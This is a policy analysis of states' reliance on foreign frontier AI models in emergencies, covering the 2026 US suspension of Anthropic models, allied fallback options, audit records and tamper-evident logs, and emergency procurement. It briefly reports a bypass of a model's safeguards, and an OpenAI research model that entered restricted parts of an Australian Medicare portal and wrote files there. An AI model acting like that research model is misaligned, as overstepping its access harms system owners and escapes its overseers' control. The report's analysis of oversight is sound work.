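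The controls lasted 18 days. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for exports, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed them and that no such review was required. He said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". S&P Global (2026) reports that he also declined to confirm whether a warning from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter, and insisted that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call".

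The letter's legal weakness gives a foreign government little protection, because courts can be slow. The Brussels court took months to rule against AstraZeneca, and a cyber attack could be over before an American judge considered the case. The letter was also confidential, so a foreign agency would have no chance to object and might learn of it only when the model stopped responding.

### The unpublished federal framework

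President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that told agencies to set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing. The Commerce letter, which came ten days later, was an example of what could happen to a company outside the system.

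On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The list had about 20 approved names, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI released the model more widely in July, after the administration agreed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called extensive safety testing reasonable but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*).

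Two people told CNBC that by mid-July the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, needed government approval through a scheme called Gold Eagle (CNBC's report is summarised in Constantin 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House says taking part is voluntary.

White House officials finished the AI framework by the 1 August deadline but declined to publish it, and they would not say who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The plan exempts lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, and this matters for a state that depends on foreign providers. The text was still secret in mid-October, and outsiders could not tell whether it stops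 companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. An ally's cyber agency therefore can't find out from any public document whether its supplier may serve it on the day a new model is released.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the letter made the voluntary system compulsory. The think tank regularly criticizes Trump, but others who deal with the system describe it similarly. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks that PYMNTS reported.

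There is less disagreement about whether a government should have the power to restrict a model. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, if the president discloses the restriction and the courts can review it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law. Neither proposal would give an allied government a say, and a published process would help it mainly by making restrictions more predictable.

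### Were defenders left exposed?

Anthropic and the US government gave much the same reason for restricting these models: a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The danger was real, since Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview completed expert-level cyber tasks more than 70% of the time, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) from the Brussels think tank CEPS. The Commerce Department acted on a report that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, which would have given any customer some of that ability.

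Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without any trick. If that is right, the order did little to hold back attackers, who could have used another model. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in defending its product, and it said it had seen only verbal evidence and a report it believed to be the basis of the order. It also conceded that somebody would probably find a much broader way around the safeguards one day.

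A restriction of this kind gives defenders roughly four to seven months, the time by which open-weight models lag on cyber tasks, before anyone can download a similar model. This helps only if defenders use the time to find and repair flaws, and shutting out allied agencies wastes part of it. Admitting every agency that asks is also risky, since each new user could misuse the model, lose its login details to a spy or leak a list of unrepaired flaws.

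Europe was less exposed than its politicians suggested, because much of the software that European hospitals and banks run comes from companies that were inside Glasswing. When Apple or Cisco repairs a flaw, customers in Lyon get the repair as well as customers in Ohio. But organizations outside Glasswing could not check the code that only they use, such as a national health register or a bank's old payment system, or the way they had set up their own networks, and a place in Glasswing would have helped them do so.

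Nationality was also a poor guide to risk. The order shut out ENISA and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, but also the Americans who protect power and water systems, who had no access to Mythos 5 until 26 June. JPMorgan cut off its staff in Hong Kong, according to heise, though the bank wasn't a target. Exempting trusted defenders, as Commerce did two weeks later, would have addressed the stated concern from the start, and nothing about that exemption required the defenders to be American.

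### Apps, vaccines and satellites

Governments have depended on foreign suppliers in emergencies before. In April 2020, Apple and Google announced a system for contact-tracing apps that would let phones use Bluetooth to record which other phones had been nearby. The companies allowed only public health authorities to use it, barred the apps from collecting location data, and required that the records stay on people's phones unless they chose to share them after a positive test. Apps that didn't use the system had trouble working on iPhones, because Apple limits what apps can do with Bluetooth in the background.

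Britain and France both wanted a central database, which they argued would help them understand the epidemic. Britain tested its own app on the Isle of Wight and found that it detected about 4% of nearby iPhones, compared with 75% of Android phones. Britain abandoned the app on 18 June, after spending about £12m, and in September launched a new one on the companies' terms. An analysis in *Nature* led by Chris Wymant estimated that the new app prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 infections by the end of the year.

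France asked Apple to relax the Bluetooth limit, and Apple refused. The French government kept its central design on the ground that public health decisions belong to the state, but the resulting app was much less useful. Three weeks after launch, it had 1.9 million downloads and had warned 14 people. Later versions had many more users, largely because people could store their vaccination certificates in them.

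Many privacy researchers thought the companies' terms protected citizens better than the French and British plans, so the companies were not simply overruling the public interest. But they still had the final say over the apps during the emergency. In April 2021, they blocked an update to the English and Welsh app that would have asked people who tested positive to upload a list of places they had visited.

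With vaccines, it was governments that stopped deliveries. The EU began to require permission for exports in January 2021, and in early March Italy blocked 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. Europe had used the kind of power against a friendly country that it would itself resent in 2026. Australia could absorb the loss because CSL, a Melbourne company, was already making the vaccine under licence and released its first doses that month.

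Bangladesh had no such factory. It had ordered 30 million doses from the Serum Institute of India and received about 7 million before India stopped most exports that spring to deal with its own epidemic. Bangladesh suspended first injections in April and turned to China. India had a stronger excuse than the United States had in June 2026, because exporting doses left fewer for Indians, whereas a European query to Mythos takes only a little computing capacity from Americans.

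Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the closest comparison to hosted AI because the company can change coverage remotely and at once. Ukraine's digital minister asked Elon Musk for the service on Twitter two days after Russia's full invasion in February 2022, and it began within hours. That September, Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet, and Musk refused. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched the service off, then corrected this to say that it had never been on there. In either case, the drones' operators had no coverage.

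Ukraine came to depend on Starlink through a good deal made in a hurry, which gave it a service nobody else could offer but no contract specifying where the service had to work or who could limit it. SpaceX later complained about the cost, and the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for part of the service in June 2023. That made the supply steadier and gave Washington more control over it. In February 2025, Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off while they pressed for a deal on its minerals, which Musk denied. The EU's planned alternative, a satellite network called IRIS², will cost about €10.6bn and won't be fully working until around 2030.

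### What a dependent state can do

An agency that wants a fallback against this kind of failure has to look beyond a second American company, because in the last week of June the US government was controlling access to the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Each option below still leaves someone able to stop the supply, though it is not always the same party.

| Option | Capability compared with the best models | Who could still stop it |
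|---|---|---|
| Negotiate jointly for hosted access | Level, or one version behind | The provider and its home government |
| Use regulatory powers | Level, if the provider gives way | The provider, by leaving the market, and its home government |
| Run an open-weight model | Four to seven months behind on cyber tasks | Nobody, once it is installed |
| Fund a domestic developer | Behind, by a margin nobody has measured well | The developer, and whoever exports its chips |
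| Sign a supply guarantee | Level, while the promise holds | The home government, by breaking its promise |

**Joint negotiation** takes little more than officials' time. The EU, which had bought its vaccines jointly, approached Anthropic through the Commission and ENISA and got an offer within days of a visit to San Francisco, but usable access took another three months. A group of states is a more attractive customer than a single state, but its fallback is no better than its members' unless they also build something together. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Pooling would improve the group's fallback. The group would also have to settle who may send requests and who sees the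 results, because a national agency can't wait for ENISA to get to its request during an attack.

The Commission could use its regulatory powers as a threat. In May its spokesman said that the EU's AI Office would secure access to Mythos, if necessary, once its enforcement powers began in August. ENISA was testing the model in September, but it's hard to say how much the threat contributed, because the US order was no longer in force by then and talks on secure use had been under way since June. The powers are also meant for inspecting a model's risks, and a right to inspect a model doesn't oblige the company to help defend a hospital with it. If a company refuses, the regulator can fine it or, as a last resort, bar its product, but a ban would deprive the agencies of the model they wanted. A European fine would not have helped on 12 June, when Anthropic was willing to supply the model but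 American law stopped it.

An open-weight model on the state's own computers is the only option in the table that nobody can withdraw. A server with eight leading AI chips costs roughly $400,000, or about two years of usage charges at the rate of the British government's scanning pilot, so hosted access is far cheaper for light, routine work. Buying compares better for emergencies. A thousand chips would cost about $50m, plus perhaps $2m to $3m a year for electricity, while renting them around the clock at $3 an hour each costs about $26m a year. Buying pays for itself in a little over two years, if the chips stay useful that long and the state can find the engineers to run them.

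An open model that trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in early December 2026 would match those of May to early August. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed the AI Security Institute's hardest network test, came out in that period, so an agency shouldn't count on an open model to trace an intruder through a well-defended network. Attackers can download the same open models. Several strong ones come from Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. An agency should test these for planted behaviour and run them on machines cut off from the internet.

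**A domestic developer** costs far more and takes longer. France's Mistral, the EU's strongest candidate, was reportedly seeking $3.5bn in June at a valuation of $23.2bn, and Nolan describes its models as lagging behind American ones. That month the European Commission published a plan for technological sovereignty that aims for about €422bn of investment in chips, data centres, cloud services and AI over ten years, nearly six times what the EU committed for vaccines. The Commission hadn't confirmed where the money would come from. One of the plan's laws would triple data centre capacity in five to seven years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together have about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

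Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European suppliers, called the plan "very feeble" and argued that the Commission had weakened its measures for buying European under pressure from Washington. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet the plan's strict standard for European control. Sandra Wachter, who teaches technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that competing is worthwhile if the gap is a few percentage points, and would prefer smaller models that need less computing. Her point holds for code scanning but is weaker for the hardest cyber work. A government that relies on a national champion is also still exposed to hold-up, and the champion would still need chips designed in America.

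It would be cheaper for Europe to fund the ability to use existing AI models. BNP Paribas, a French bank, expanded its partnership with Mistral to prepare for AI-driven attacks, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. A government could pay engineers to adapt open models to its hospitals' software, keep the models up to date and be ready to run them in an emergency. Such a team would cost millions rather than billions, and the state would also need it for any of the larger plans.

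**A supply guarantee** between governments would be the most direct protection against another order like that of 12 June, but no public agreement of this kind covers frontier models. Britain got no exemption from the order, even though it belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply, and its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. British hospitals lost Fable 5 that night, according to the MP Al Carns.

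Defence offers partial models for a guarantee. The Pentagon has non-binding arrangements with more than a dozen allies under which each side tries to put the other's urgent orders first. In 2024, the United States also exempted Britain and Australia from many arms export licence requirements, under a law Congress passed for the three countries' joint submarine programme. A similar guarantee for AI would name the agencies that count as trusted partners, cover confidential letters as well as published rules, require notice before any cut-off, and let a partner keep running the version it already has. A law passed by Congress would be much more reliable than a presidential promise, which the president could reverse with a letter.

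Washington would want something in return, and some allies have something to offer. The Netherlands has ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Britain has one of the few public bodies able to test frontier models. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that controlling access alone might strengthen America's bargaining position in the short term but encourage allies to depend on it less. That risk gives the United States a reason to agree, although the administration that wrote the June letter didn't seem to give it much weight.

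Whichever options a state chooses, it first has to know what it would lose. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a customer may depend on a model without a contract with its maker, because the model can be built into other products, such as a coding tool that automatically sends work to the newest version. A government could find these dependencies by blocking all foreign-hosted models on its own networks for a day, after warning hospitals, and listing what stops working.

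## Keeping audit access

Months after an emergency, somebody will ask whether an agency used its frontier model lawfully and sensibly. The answer will depend on the records that the agency and the provider made at the time, because nobody can reconstruct most of them later.

### What an auditor has to see

Suppose a flood hits a country of 400 districts. The civil protection agency has enough lorries to supply 40 districts a day, so each morning it asks a hosted frontier model to rank all 400 by need, using damage reports, emergency calls and population figures. On the second day the model ranks one poor district 212th, and its position barely changes after that. At 40 districts a day, supplies reach it on the seventh day, after several people there have died. A newspaper says the agency favoured districts that vote for the government. The agency blames the model, while the company that runs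 it blames the agency's instructions.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and side letters | Agency and provider | Did the terms allow this use, and who had to check the rankings? |
| Prompts, data and outputs | Agency, and the provider if it keeps logs | Did the agency tell the model to favour some districts? |
| Model version and every change to it | Provider, if the model is hosted | Was this the model that the agency had tested? |
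| Test results | Agency and provider | Did anyone know beforehand that the model underrated poor districts? |
| Incident reports | Whoever noticed the problem | When did officials learn of the mistake, and how many lorries left after that? |
| Approvals and changes by hand | Agency | Did the model put the district 212th, or did an official move it there? |

Side letters matter because the main contract may not cover the disputed point. The Pentagon and Anthropic still disagree about whether company leaders at a December 2025 meeting offered flexibility or demanded a say in operations, and an auditor with only the signed agreement couldn't settle the question.

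The prompts and the model version are most useful together, because they let the auditor repeat the decision. Suppose the agency's instructions told the model to prefer districts with open roads, which sounds sensible when lorries are scarce. The auditor runs the second day's data through the same version 200 times with that instruction and 200 times without it, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. The district makes the first 40 in six runs with the instruction and in 170 without it. The instruction kept the district off the list, and the auditor can ask who wrote it and whether they knew that poor districts had the worst roads.

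If the provider has retired that version, the auditor has to use its successor. The newer model might put the district among the first 40 in 150 runs with the instruction and 170 without it, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the instruction hardly mattered. Asking the model to explain its ranking is a poor substitute, because language models often give plausible reasons that did not determine the answer.

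The records also have to show which output each approval refers to. If the model produced rankings at 07:02 and 07:09, and an official approved "the ranking" at 07:10, it is unclear which one the official meant. Each output needs a number, and each approval should cite it.

### What pandemic auditors could find out

British officials bought protective equipment through two lanes. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) describes a high-priority lane for offers that came through ministers' offices, members of Parliament, officials and senior health staff. In that lane, 47 of 493 suppliers won contracts, compared with 104 of 14,892 in the ordinary lane, so a supplier in the priority lane was about 14 times as likely to win one.

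That ratio doesn't prove favouritism, because a hospital director's contact may well be a better lead than a stranger's email. Both lanes also used the same eight-stage checks, and the auditors found no evidence that ministers took part in the purchasing decisions they examined. But the team hadn't always recorded who had referred a supplier, so nobody could properly test whether referred suppliers were better leads. The flood agency would have the same problem if it had kept its rankings but no record of who changed them.

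The Cabinet Office also signed a £3.2m contract in July 2020 for work that had begun four months earlier. Officials awarded £1.5bn of contracts to 71 suppliers before they standardised financial checks. Departments published only a quarter of 1,664 contracts worth more than £25,000 within the recommended 90 days. The National Audit Office concluded that it couldn't give assurance that the government had managed the risks of emergency buying in every case.

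In the UK government's *Statement on government procurement following this week's NAO report*, ministers cited urgency and a worldwide shortage as justification. These are good reasons for skipping competition and partly explain late publication, but they are a weak excuse for not recording who made a referral, which takes a few seconds. In January 2022 the High Court held that the priority lane had broken the duty to treat suppliers equally, though it thought the suppliers in that case would probably have won contracts anyway.

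The European Court of Auditors could read the European Commission's vaccine databases, emails and contracts, but it received no information about the preliminary talks for the EU's biggest vaccine contract, which covered 900 million doses and an option on 900 million more. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, conducted those talks with Pfizer and BioNTech in March 2021, although the Commission's own decision gave such talks to a joint negotiating team, which had handled them for every other contract. The auditors had asked which scientists the Commission consulted, when the talks took place, what records existed and what terms the two sides agreed.

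EU treaties entitle the auditors to any document they need for their work, and the auditors can go to court to protect that right, but a case would probably have lasted longer than the audit. Even for the other contracts, the minutes of the board that supervised the negotiators rarely recorded what they were negotiating. The Commission attributed this to urgency and the fear of leaks.

Matina Stevi of the *New York Times* asked the Commission for the text messages that von der Leyen had exchanged with Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, and went to court after it replied that it held none. The EU's General Court annulled that decision, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Access to documents* (2025). Stevi had produced consistent evidence that the texts had existed, so the Commission had to explain credibly why it couldn't find them. It hadn't said where it had searched or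 whether anyone had deleted them.

The Commission let the appeal deadline pass, as Eccles (2025) reported for Politico. It then sent the newspaper a written explanation, but not the texts, according to the Hungarian Conservative's *Pfizergate*. The newspaper won its case but still doesn't know what the messages said. Verfassungsblog's *Text Messages, Transparency, and the Rule of Law* (2025), a legal commentary, treats the judgment as a missed chance to update a 25-year-old access law.

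The Commission's internal rules explain part of this. Access Info (2025), which campaigns for open government, points out that staff must register only documents with "important information which is not short-lived", so the person who sent a text decides whether it is important enough to register. The National Archives guidance of 2026 gives American agencies similar discretion over AI material. When an agency uses AI in an emergency, it should keep everything, including side messages, until an independent archivist or auditor agrees that it can be deleted.

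Contracts were easier to obtain than texts. Members of the European Parliament and private individuals asked for the vaccine contracts in 2021 and received redacted copies. In July 2024 the General Court ruled that the Commission had hidden too much, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The Commission did not give the public sufficiently wide access* (2024). The Commission hadn't shown how publishing the clauses on compensation for injured patients would actually harm the companies. It also should have given more weight to the public's interest in knowing who negotiated the contracts, because the public can't check for conflicts of interest when the declarations are anonymous.

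The European Commission noted in its reply that the court had let the companies keep production sites, intellectual property terms, down payments and delivery schedules secret. The Commission appealed on the rest. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Rantos* (2026), an adviser to the higher court proposed rejecting the appeals in June 2026. The judges had apparently not ruled by early December, when the request was five years old. Such access rulings help historians and the next government's negotiators, but they come too late to correct an emergency purchase.

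American auditors ran into trouble with "other transaction" agreements, which Congress lets certain agencies make outside the ordinary procurement rules so that the two sides can write their own terms. These agreements attract start-ups that don't want to build a special accounting system or give up intellectual property for one government order. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) found that three departments had committed at least $12.5bn in this way by March 2021, mostly for vaccines. That was 23% of their pandemic spending, whereas such agreements made up 2% of their total spending in 2019.

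The public database gave a misleading picture of these deals. Officials hadn't labelled $1.6bn of them as pandemic agreements, nearly all because one HHS office had entered its agreements as ordinary contracts. The database listed another $7.2bn as going to one management firm, which had passed almost all of it to five drug companies. Congress also weakened its own oversight in March 2020, when it let the Pentagon tell the defence committees about prototype agreements worth more than $500m after making them, instead of the usual 30 days before.

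GAO made 14 recommendations and has closed 12 of them. The database improved in June 2022, when it became able to show which companies work under a management firm. But four of the closed recommendations asked agencies only to consider a consistent way of tracking these agreements in national emergencies. A board of officials discussed the idea in February 2022 and saw no need for it, and GAO marked all four as implemented.

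These agreements are common in defence AI, and the Pentagon's 2025 deal with Anthropic was one of them.

### American routes to AI records

Negotiated US agency contracts must normally let the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, examine the contractor's records directly related to the contract until three years after the final payment. But the standard clause for commercial products doesn't require a company to create or keep records that it wouldn't otherwise have. If an AI provider deletes prompts after 30 days, as many customers ask it to, GAO may no longer be able to examine them.

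For prototype "other transaction" agreements, the audit right applies only above $5m. It also doesn't cover a company that has given no government body audit access in the previous year, which could describe a young AI company that an agency turns to in a crisis. An official should therefore list the records in the contract, say who keeps each one, and require them to be kept for more than three years. Since European courts were still dealing in 2026 with vaccine contracts from 2020, ten years seems a sensible minimum. Negotiators tend to trade such terms away, so requiring them by statute would be more dependable.

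Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government require information from companies without a contract. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order, which required companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the weights and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final.

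The power survived, so a president could use it again while the Act is in force. It would help an auditor only indirectly. The reports went to a department of the executive branch, and the Act restricts publishing what companies submit in confidence. The reports also covered how companies built their models, whereas the flood auditor mostly needs to know how an agency used one.

Government test institutes have a similar limit. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test major models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. An auditor could use their results to find out what officials knew about a model's weaknesses, and an institute would be a good place to keep an agency's tests. But the developers can withdraw from these agreements, and both institutes belong to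 the governments whose conduct may be in question. The White House also has a framework for new models, part of what *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) calls secret safety measures. Because the framework is unpublished, outside auditors cannot use it as a standard.

### The EU's AI Act

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. These are the strongest inspection powers that any Western government has over frontier models, but they are for checking whether developers obey the Act and don't cover an agency's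 approvals or the reasons for its instructions.

The Act's rules on high-risk systems come closer. The high-risk list includes systems that set priorities for sending emergency services, so the flood ranking would arguably count. The agency would then have to assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for an audit. The National Audit Office worked quickly and still reported eight months after the British government began its emergency buying. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk rules, by up to 16 months for uses of this kind, so an official needs to check which of them already apply.

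A provider normally has to complete an assessment before anyone uses a high-risk system. Article 46 lets a national authority allow earlier use for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health. In urgent cases, the police or a civil protection agency can start without permission if they apply for it during the use or without undue delay afterwards. The authority may approve the use only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, including automatic logging and human oversight. An emergency can therefore delay the assessment, but it doesn't remove the duty to keep logs.

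The Act could destroy evidence, because if the authority refuses approval, the agency must stop using the system at once and discard its results and outputs. This protects people from decisions made by an unapproved system, but in the flood case it would also delete the rankings that showed why the lorries went elsewhere. A better rule would forbid the agency to act on the outputs but require it to send a sealed copy to the auditor. The Act does not apply at all to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

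### The American bills of 2026

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would give auditors the most access, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

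Resident evaluators could see things that no document request would reveal. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) says that the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that build them, and that outsiders know very little about how they are used there. It recommends that developers tell selected government agencies what these systems can do, and suggests that a government could offer access to energy and better security in return. A resident evaluator could also confirm which version of a model an agency was using on a given day.

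The vaccine programme partly supports the idea. The European Court of Auditors reported that American officials inside manufacturers' plants helped their government understand what the companies could produce and where they struggled. But identifying a problem doesn't ensure that it gets fixed. Emergent ruined vaccine even after an expert had warned about its staffing. Resident inspectors can also grow too close to the people they watch, which is why the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its own to another plant after at most seven years.

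Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes how governments now view advanced AI as a strategic national asset, which complicates all three bills. The Commerce Department wants American models to win abroad, and other parts of the government depend on them at home, so the department is not a neutral inspector. An evaluator's findings should therefore go to Congress as well as to the department.

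### Late notice: the Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research model that was looking into the cost of Australian public healthcare got into restricted parts of a government website for Medicare statistics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the company told the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). How much of the delay OpenAI could have avoided depends on when its staff noticed the intrusion.

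The harm seems to have been small. Much of the portal was public, and Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that neither side had found evidence of access to patients' records. OpenAI said the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese said the model also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) adds that three other government systems may have been compromised.

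The public learned of the breach on 24 September, two weeks after the agency did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that show delays within the government as well. A government that criticises a company for disclosing late should expect auditors to examine its own timing.

No contract clause would have helped, because Australia was the victim in this incident, not the customer. Other laws would have helped only partly. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, but to the Commission's AI Office rather than the owner of the affected system. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it counts a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured, so the Medicare intrusion would probably not qualify.

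A useful rule would require the developer to tell the owner of an affected system within, say, 72 hours of finding good evidence of an intrusion, however minor it looks, and to preserve the agent's full record of its actions. In the Medicare case, investigators could compare that record with the server's logs to settle whether the model wrote any files. With only one of the two, they would have to trust whoever held it.

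The same duty should apply when the government is the customer. GSA's clause allows a supplier seven days to report a harmful change. In that time the flood agency's lorries would reach 280 of the 400 districts, so an emergency contract needs a deadline in hours. The company should notify the auditor at the same time as the agency, because an agency that relies on the supplier may prefer to deal with the matter quietly.

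### Trade secrets, classified work and speed

Companies object that auditors will expose their trade secrets, which is a strong argument against publishing everything but a fairly weak one against an audit. An auditor who wants to repeat the flood ranking needs to query the old version of the model but doesn't need a copy of the weights, so the provider can keep that version on its own machines and let the auditor use it there. Storing a few terabytes of weights costs perhaps $1,000 a year. Keeping the old software working costs more, and the contract should cover that expense.

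The European rulings suggest letting an auditor read the whole contract and publishing everything except the clauses whose disclosure the company can show would cause specific harm. Prices and computing capacity might stay secret for a few years. There is much less reason to withhold the clauses on who pays for mistakes, what uses the contract permits and who approved them.

The objection about classified use is more serious, since a log of what military analysts asked a model would be very valuable to an enemy. But governments already have reviewers with security clearances. In the United States, some work for GAO and for the inspectors general, who investigate from inside each department. Britain has judicial commissioners, serving or retired senior judges who review surveillance warrants. The harder problem is that few cleared auditors know how to test an AI model. An audit office would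 need to train a small team before an emergency, perhaps with the test institutes' help.

Officials most often object that audits would slow the emergency response, and British surveillance law has a good way of handling this problem. A minister can issue an urgent warrant without waiting for a judge, but a judicial commissioner must review it within three working days. If the commissioner refuses to approve it, the warrant ends. The flood agency could likewise start at once and have an independent reviewer check the instructions, model version and approvals within three days. The reviewer might notice that the poorest districts were all near the bottom of the list while there was still time to send lorries.

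Review after the event works only if nobody can tidy up the records first. Sealed logs can prevent that:

1. The system saves each prompt, output and approval as it happens, and computes a short digital fingerprint of the entry. Changing a single character in the entry changes the fingerprint.
2. Each fingerprint also covers the one before it, so removing or altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on.
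3. Every hour the system sends the latest fingerprint to the auditor, who learns nothing from it about the contents.
4. When the auditor later opens the log, a mismatch with the stored fingerprints reveals that somebody has changed it.

The official does no extra work, and the text takes up very little storage. But logs of emergency calls contain personal information that a thief could use, so the agency should encrypt them and give the auditor one of the two keys needed to open them. A sealed log proves only that nobody changed what the system recorded, and it would not include a question an official put to a model on a private phone. For a hosted model, the auditor can compare the log with the provider's bill, which is based on how much text went in and out. If the bill covers a third more text than the log, somebody used the service off the record.

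### When the supplier cannot see the use

Title VII, the AI Act's evaluation powers, the test institutes and the three American bills all help the state inspect companies, but hardly any of them give anyone a way to inspect the state itself. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice analysis, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards have to cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases.

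The provider of an ordinary hosted model can sometimes notice abuse. This arrangement is uncomfortable because it lets a private company see into public operations, and the company has a commercial reason to keep its customer happy. Installing the model on a government network, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, removes the only outside view of how the model is used.

Inspectors general are the obvious replacement, and they can read classified files, but a president can remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17, including the one at the Pentagon. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. GAO is more independent of the president because it answers to Congress. It can sue an agency that withholds records, but not over records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. Congressional committees can request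 almost anything, though one controlled by the president's party may be unwilling to do so.

Since each of these bodies can fail, an emergency system should send its sealed fingerprints to at least two of them, one outside the executive branch. An overseer could also use Claude Gov's risk scores, which Anthropic can't read. The department could send the scores, without the text of the requests, to an inspector general and cleared GAO staff, who could ask to read the requests behind an unusual cluster of high scores. The supplier would learn nothing about operations. The department might object that the scores reflect a company's idea of risk, and the scores would certainly flag some innocent work, such as an analyst reading about weapons. But the overseers would decide what to look into, and a score wouldn't block anyone's request.

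Some of the supplier's staff may still see how an agency uses a model. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon calls for cleared OpenAI engineers to be involved, and they could notice a use that violates the contract or the law. They would risk their clearances and their employer's contract by reporting it. The agreement should name the inspector general and the congressional committee they may report to, and bar both the agency and the company from punishing them for doing so.

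## Ending the arrangement when the emergency is over

An agency that bought access to a frontier model in a hurry may find it hard to leave a year later. Its staff have learned to work with one model, and its files are in the supplier's formats. Officials extend the contract because a competition would take longer than the time left on it. The emergency powers behind the purchase may still be in force, so nobody has to ask whether the purchase is still necessary.

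The supplier can charge more at renewal if switching would be expensive for the agency. For example, if a rival offers an equally good model at cost, but switching to it would cost the agency $60m, the half-and-half rule lets the current supplier charge $30m above its own costs.

### From a £1 data store to a £330m platform

In March 2020, the National Health Service (NHS) in England needed daily data on beds, ventilators and staff from hospitals that kept separate records. Palantir, an American data company known for its military and intelligence work, provided the software for a Covid data store for £1.

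| Date | Contract | Price | Open competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Three-month trial of the data store | £1 | No |
| December 2020 | Two more years of the software | £23.5m | No |
| June 2023 | Keeping the service going until a new platform was ready | about £25m | No |
| November 2023 | Federated Data Platform, for up to seven years | up to £330m | Yes |

Nobody could reasonably have run a full competition in March 2020, but by December the emergency was a much weaker excuse for skipping one. The news site openDemocracy sued over the December contract, and the government agreed to consult the public before extending Palantir's work beyond Covid.

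The data store also relied on an emergency power. In March 2020, the health secretary ordered NHS bodies to share confidential patient information for Covid purposes. The order was due to lapse that September, but ministers kept renewing it until June 2022, and Palantir's contracts continued after that.

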